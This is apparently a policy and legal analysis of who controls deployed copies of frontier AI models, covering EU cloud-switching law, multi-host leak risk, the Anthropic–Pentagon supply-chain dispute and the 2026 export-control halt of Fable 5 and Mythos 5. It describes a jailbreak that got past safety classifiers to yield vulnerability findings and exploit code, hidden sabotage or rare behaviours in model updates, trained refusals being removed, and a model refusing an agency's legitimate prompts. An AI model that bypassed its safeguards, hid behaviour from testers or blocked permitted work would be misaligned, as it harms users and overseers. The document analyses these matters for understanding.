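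- The provider must give reasonable help and take care to keep the customer's business running, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains.
- From 12 January 2027, the provider generally can't charge for the switch itself.

These rights are useful to a European developer that rents machines. The Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the contract to let the customer move its "exportable data and digital assets", which should include weights that the developer uploaded. A host that refused to hand over the only copy of a model would be breaking EU law and perhaps its contract. Traditional English property law, by contrast, would give the developer very little protection.

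The Act does less to remove financial barriers to leaving. A provider can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, as Mishcon de Reya point out. If D has committed to spend $10 billion, the penalty for leaving halfway through could be large enough to make it stay. D may also have a right to complete its move in three months, but no other host is required to have chips available for it.

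Anthropic would have difficulty using the Act for its main agreements, because the switching terms apply to contracts with customers based in the EU. The French developer Mistral is a better candidate. But some of the rules do not apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer, and a huge cluster designed for one developer might well count as one. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) also describes it as unclear whether AI sold as a service is covered.

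A company that buys access to D's model through H's managed service gets even less. It can take its own data to another provider, but according to *Cloud and Edge Computing Services*, H may hold back anything protected by its own or a third party's intellectual property or trade secrets. That would almost certainly include the weights. These rights are meant to help customers leave, so they don't prevent H from suspending a customer's access.

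### Whether more hosts make a developer safer

Many investors like developers to use several hosts. An analyst quoted by Morningstar thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller laboratories because it has spread its computing among so many providers. If one host fails, raises its prices or gets into a dispute with Anthropic, the others can take over some of the work. Having alternatives also strengthens a developer's position in negotiations.

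Each host that stores the weights is another place they can leak from, with its own engineers, contractors and security faults. When someone wants the model halted, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, each host may also have to stop running it.

To calculate roughly how the two effects grow, suppose all the hosts are the same size and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights. The 1 percent is invented, but the pattern would be similar with another small number.

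| Number of hosts | Idle capacity D needs to survive losing one | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can't survive it | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |

Going from one host to four greatly improves D's chances of staying online. Going from four to ten saves some idle capacity, but it more than doubles the risk of a leak. Real hosts differ a lot, and a small company that has only just started renting out chips could easily be a worse custodian than Google, so adding one might increase the risk by more than the table shows.

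The number of hosts has less effect on a halt if D cooperates and rents all the machines, because D can shut down its own software everywhere. It matters much more if D refuses, because someone would then have to reach every host separately and might struggle even to find them all. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and found that the prospectus never names Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Akamai may not hold any weights, but an official who used the prospectus as a list of hosts would not know to ask Akamai.

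Managed services are harder to halt, even with the developer's help, because the developer has to contact each provider and wait. A developer worried about this could rent machines from several hosts for ordinary models, keep its most dangerous model with one or two hosts it trusts, and not offer that model through managed services. It would lose some sales, particularly to companies that already buy everything through AWS.

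## Claude on classified Pentagon networks

A developer that sells its model through Amazon's Bedrock can at least ask AWS to shut a copy down. Anthropic had less recourse with the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It couldn't shut them down itself or see what their users, who worked for the US military, asked them. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with the model, and the lawsuits that followed produced unusually detailed sworn evidence about who controlled the running copies.

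### From the 2025 contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security users and supplies through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

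Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to this policy.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted a new contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons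 and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude if it preferred another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

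### The order to remove Claude

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

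Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days. Lin dates that order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the beginning of September.

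Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. A firewall stops an agency's employees from reaching a model but doesn't affect the weights, which may be in someone else's data centre. The Pentagon had more to remove because its contractors had also built Claude into products and services it used.

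Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government-wide ban and one of the designations on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

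Even Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. A judge could lift an unlawful ban, but Anthropic had no way to turn the model back on if the department chose to leave it off. On 25 September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal had taken longer than the 180 days.

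### Whether Anthropic had a kill switch

The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or even shut it off.

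Anthropic answered with declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. As the Northern District of California ruling summarises their evidence, Claude worked like this on the department's systems:

- Anthropic provided the model to the department or its main contractor and had no further part in deploying it.
- The deployed model was static, so it could not degrade or change by itself.
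- Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- It could not read the department's prompts. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.
- It could not send a patch, as an ordinary software company does. It had to train a new model to replace the old one completely.
- The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model, and the department had to approve it before anyone used it.

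In these tests, evaluators gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. With commercial customers, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene.

Kaplan and Ramasamy work for Anthropic, so they had an interest in giving this account. The government was well placed to contradict it, because the copies ran on systems the department supervised, but it produced no evidence that Anthropic had any such access. The department also audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit found any.

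Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, though it did not concede that future versions of Claude would be safe.

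Lin treated the government's failure to offer evidence on remote access as a concession. This is stronger evidence than a company's assurances to its customers, because the government had every reason to dispute the point, but it is not an independent inspection. It also concerns only Anthropic, and whoever operated the machines could presumably still stop Claude.

### What the two courts made of it

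On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The designation before her relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract, and without remote access it could not do what Michael's memo mainly warned about.

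The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department decided when to install new models, tested them first, and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Many suppliers of defence software could try to hide something in an update, but Anthropic differed from them because it had asked questions and criticised the department in public.

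She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for that criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" about a new contract.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The section covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department of War had "ample support" for seeing such a risk in Claude.

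The majority decided that the statute does not require a bad motive or secrecy, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a developer can be a supply-chain risk for openly training a model to refuse certain tasks.

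Anthropic's lack of access therefore did not settle the case. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic can't redesign a static copy, so the fear must concern new versions, which the department would need in order to keep up with the technology. Anthropic shapes their behaviour by training Claude to follow a written constitution and not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The majority noted that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

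Lin had described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The two courts also interpreted a second incident differently, in which an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The majority thought this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin emphasised that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei told the department he had no objection to it.

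| Question | California, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does it have to be hostile or covert? | Yes | No |
| Does the lack of remote access help Anthropic? | Yes, it removes the main risk the government cited | Not enough, since Anthropic still designs the model |
| What about new versions? | The department can test them and refuse them | The department could reasonably fear restrictions built into them |
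| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As CCIA quotes her, she thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor that can and will enforce limits the department considers unreasonable a definite manipulator rather than a potential one. Under that definition, a developer could lose the customer for building its licence terms into a model, even if it explained the terms in advance.

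Because the statutes differ, both rulings can stand. But the judges also disagree about how well testing protects the department. An open refusal should be easy to find, since evaluators can ask the new model to do the job. A behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find, and Rao had a point when she called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. But the models from the government's other suppliers are equally opaque, which is a problem for its case. A supplier that wanted to sabotage a model would also probably not announce its objections first.

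On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government separately appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

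The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' Pentagon work unless the full court intervenes. Section 4713 does not support Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the government no longer defends that ban.

### If Anthropic had told the Pentagon to stop

Anthropic never tried to halt Claude on the Pentagon's networks. It wanted to keep supplying the model, and the Pentagon wanted to remove it. Any account of what would have happened if Anthropic had wanted to halt Claude and the Pentagon had wanted to keep it is an inference from the evidence.

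Suppose that in early 2026, an intelligence unit had begun using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, so it would have depended on a contractor, an official or a journalist to tell it. It could then have demanded that the unit stop, but the unit could have ignored the demand and kept using the same model for as long as the machines ran.

Anthropic would have had to go to court to stop the unit. Contract claims against the federal government normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money and could not simply order the unit to stop. The partner company that had accepted the usage policy would have been easier to sue. It might have cut the unit off to avoid a lawsuit, but it would also have worried about losing the Pentagon's business. A judge asked for an injunction might well have hesitated to interfere with military AI, as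 the D.C. Circuit did in April.

Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions was based on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Such a requirement could be very awkward for a commander who intended to obey it. But the complaint looks weaker because a commander who didn't call would still have had a working model, unless the model itself refused the task.

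A trained refusal is the only restriction that moves with a model's weights. Lin found that the usage policy on the department's systems was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. So the two disputed restrictions depended on the contract, while some other limits, such as those on weapons of mass destruction, were part of Claude's training. Someone with readable weights, a training set-up and enough expertise can often train refusals away. Neither court indicates whether the department had the access or permission to do that.

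### Holding back the next model

Anthropic still decided what to train next and who could use it. Its new model, Mythos, shows how valuable that control can be. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited in the Northern District of California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos at around the same time. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, which had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

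Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really believe its own warnings. It is also good evidence that custody of the weights was not enough for the government, which already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off remotely, and still wanted something only Anthropic could supply.

A developer's leverage from refusing to supply its next model depends on its competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the department loses little by switching. Refusing to supply the next model also does nothing to stop misuse of the one the department already has.

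Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the department's terms. He did not carry out the threat, so no judge decided whether the Act could force a company to train a new model or to leave out restrictions it considered essential. Compelling a company to hand over existing files would be much simpler than compelling its researchers to do good work. The government can also stop a developer from supplying anyone, as it did to Anthropic with an export-control order in June 2026.

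### The missing contract and the unnamed hosts

The 2025 agreement and the contracts through which Anthropic's partners supplied Claude are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the department's right to use a version ever expired, whether Anthropic could withdraw a version, or what had to happen to the files when the contracts ended. Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled the contracts, but the government's lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

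The rulings don't name the hosts either. Lin mentions "partner platforms", "third-party cloud providers" and a prime contractor. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies with the software company Palantir and AWS. These are the obvious candidates, but the announcement doesn't show where the weights were in 2026. If they were in a commercial host's classified data centre, the host had physical custody and the department controlled it through contracts and security rules. If they were on the department's own servers, Anthropic had even fewer people it could ask to stop running the model.

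The passages of the removal order that Lin quotes cover systems, networks and contracts, but not how to confirm that the files were gone. Anthropic would have to rely on the department or its partners for that confirmation.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI had made a similar arrangement with a different part of the government. In January 2025, it announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories would share the model, and Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network.

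Custody is easier to identify here than in Claude's case, because the laboratory operates the supercomputer. Once a model is running on a classified network that OpenAI can't reach, OpenAI should be in much the same position as Anthropic was. It could decline to provide a newer model, but it would need the laboratory's cooperation to stop the old one.

OpenAI described one safeguard that does not depend on remote access. For work on nuclear security, it promised a careful review of each use and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Those researchers could learn of a use that OpenAI objected to, but they would still have to persuade the laboratory to stop it. Anthropic had no technical way to see such uses of Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

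## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department forbade it to let foreigners use them. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks in the same way.

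### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

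AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 through Bedrock, its managed service, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. On Bedrock, AWS launched the model in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so a copy of the weights was presumably in Sweden from the first day. Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot also offered the model. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so it could look for misuse. Bedrock customers had to accept this before they could use the model, so Anthropic could see prompts and answers on Bedrock that it usually can't.

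### From a phone call to a shutdown

The fullest account of the hours before the order is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources in the administration and close to Anthropic. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, they phoned Anthropic at 1 pm to say it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe.

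Fable 5 was still running when the deadline passed. The letter came at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

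Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, and could probably have blocked most other users abroad by IP address. But it had no reliable way to tell a French citizen in Boston from an American there, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
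| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The times of the two announcements come from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown, which copies companies' status pages, filed both notices as "minor" outages. The notices don't show how long the engineering took. Amodei and his colleagues were also talking to the administration that day, and those talks may have taken up some of the three and a half hours between the letter and the first notice.

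Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same AWS statement, which covered "all users in all regions". Anthropic had to ask because AWS controls the copies on Bedrock. AWS agreed within about four hours of the letter. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. The halt took less than five hours with every known host cooperating, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a host had refused.

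### Which services came back, and when

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic another letter. It allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and there were more than 100 of them according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*.

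The exemption left out Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Because both products use the same model, the exemption makes more sense as a way to control users than as a way to control the files. Officials can vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day and that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible".

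| Service | Who runs the model | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's app and developer platform | Anthropic | 1 July, reported by 12:20 pm Eastern |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | 1 July, working for at least one user by 2:50 am Eastern |
| Google Cloud | Google | Soon afterwards, exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Microsoft's cloud | Soon afterwards, exact date unclear |

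Amazon Bedrock seems to have restored Fable 5 before Anthropic did. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, described an early test in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). At 8 am, 9to5Mac was still waiting for the model to return to Anthropic's own services. Bove (2026) reported at 12:20 pm, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

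Bedrock was only partly back. Classmethod got an answer through AWS's American regions, but the global route returned errors and another interface did not recognise the model. AWS now listed Fable 5 in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm.

GitHub also restored the model on 1 July, as GitHub (2026) announced on X. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's launch on 9 June but not its suspension or return.

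The order in which the services returned is poor evidence about custody. If custody had determined the order, Bedrock would have returned late. Foundry would have returned with Anthropic's own services, since Anthropic itself operates Claude there, according to Microsoft. Instead, Bedrock returned early, and Anthropic grouped Foundry with the other clouds. Each cloud company also had to connect updated classifiers, find computing capacity and test the result, which takes time regardless of who holds the weights.

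AWS probably kept the weights throughout the halt and cut off only access to the model, since Bedrock was answering requests within hours of the controls ending. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, writes that customers got the same model as in June, with only the classifiers changed. AI Gateway is a service from the web-hosting company Vercel that passes requests on to many developers' models.

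### When answering a question became an export

An is-informed letter from Commerce tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, typically about particular Chinese customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The letters are private, and public restrictions often follow. Commerce had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

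Commerce did not publish the letter to Anthropic. By Mayer Brown's account, Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models to a foreign person, and Commerce claimed two sources of authority:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
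- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both make an order like this harder to justify. Commerce used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to stop Canadians and Anthropic's engineers from using a model. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing a risk, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of such a risk.

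The 2018 Act poses a different problem because it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify that item. If Commerce meant that the models themselves were controlled technology, as opposed to their weights or source code, that position was also new.

Commerce departed most sharply from past practice by treating each foreigner's remote access to the model as a "release" that needed a licence. A foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets text back, while the weights stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that letting foreigners use cloud software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The industry relied on that advice, which was still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

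Commerce could reply that a hacking model is different from payroll software because its output may be a working cyberattack. Mayer Brown suggests a similarly narrow reading, in which Commerce wanted to control what the models could produce, not to claim power over AI models in general. That reading would justify requiring a licence for questions about software flaws, but it is a strained justification for an order that also blocked foreigners from making harmless requests, such as asking for a poem.

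Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because legislators sometimes write a power into law only to settle a dispute over whether it already exists.

### How serious the jailbreak was

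According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June describes a much milder jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that the model had once also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

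Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these tests were sound, blocking Fable 5 deprived foreign hackers of very little, because they could have used Kimi.

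Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the report did not justify anything like the government's reaction. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system would ask.

The government's case depended more on the model behind the safeguards than on this report. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, and that the administration needed to review models at that level so it could strengthen its own defences first. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and thought the company could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

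This is a good argument for a short pause. On Friday afternoon nobody could rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broad one, and a pause, unlike a cyberattack, could be reversed. It is a weaker argument for keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days. By Anthropic's account, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

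Anthropic objected to the procedure as well. Commerce's letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only spoken evidence. A source close to the company said it had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with clear and fair rules. It also warned that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

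### Amazon's part in it

Amazon, already Anthropic's investor, host, reseller and rival, also supplied the report that led to one of Anthropic's models being taken off the market. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, while Axios' sources said Amazon made the call. According to 9to5Mac, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House.

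Amazon might have benefited from the removal of a competitor's best model, but it was also hurting its own investment and withdrawing a product it had launched three days earlier. The calls from at least five other companies also make a purely commercial plot less likely, though mixed motives remain possible.

As a host, AWS could presumably have stopped offering Fable 5 on Bedrock without asking anyone, but people would then have used it through Anthropic or Google Cloud. By going to the government, Amazon helped bring about a halt on every platform, including its competitors'. It later worked with Anthropic to review the evidence, and joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity.

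### The terms for lifting the order

In a passage from Politico that 9to5Mac quotes, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls gives three reasons. Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on procedures for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
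- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It assigns staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint work with the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. When it does, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. None of the published terms limits where Anthropic may store the weights or which hosts may hold copies.

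One person told Axios that the June letter amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". Another developer's release two weeks later somewhat supports this. According to Mayer Brown, on 26 June that developer released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, without having received an order.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had a contract for Fable 5 but no copy of it. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Among other things, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model, which was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer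 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

Even a quick victory might not have restored Legion's service. If a judge had cancelled the order, Anthropic could have turned the model back on, but it would still have had to choose to do so while negotiating with the same officials.

Anthropic restored access eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was always about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Legion could have tried to continue by arguing that Commerce might do the same again, an argument judges sometimes accept. Because it stopped, the court did not decide whether remote access to a model is an export, and Commerce can still claim that it is.

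### Copies beyond Anthropic's control

The June order restricted what Anthropic could do from then on but did not require anyone to delete any files. The copy of the weights in Stockholm had left the United States before Commerce wrote its letter, and the order was effective there because AWS, an American company, was willing to help. If an unwilling Swedish company had been running that copy, Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract and perhaps a Swedish court.

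Suppose a licensee had its own readable copy of the weights in Ohio. An is-informed letter binds the company that receives it, so the licensee could have kept serving American users until Commerce sent it a letter too.

If L were instead in Germany, with the copy on its own servers, American export rules could still restrict it from passing the file to someone else, because they apply to US-made items even after they go abroad. But L could argue that continuing to run a file it already had was not an export. If L did business in America, the US government could threaten that business, as the judge in Chicago did with Hytera.

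A stolen copy would be harder still to control. Commerce could prosecute the thief for exporting the weights without a licence, and the regulations forbid others to store or use an item if they know about the violation. That should deter established hosts, but it would do little to stop thousands of anonymous people from downloading a torrent. Some of them might argue that American export rules generally don't cover published technology, though the government would presumably reply that theft doesn't count as publication.

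### Controlling files and controlling access

Governments can restrict where a model's weights go or who may use the model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, did the first by extending export controls to certain model weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule, but then went much further with Fable 5 by restricting access to the model too.

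China proposed narrower export controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

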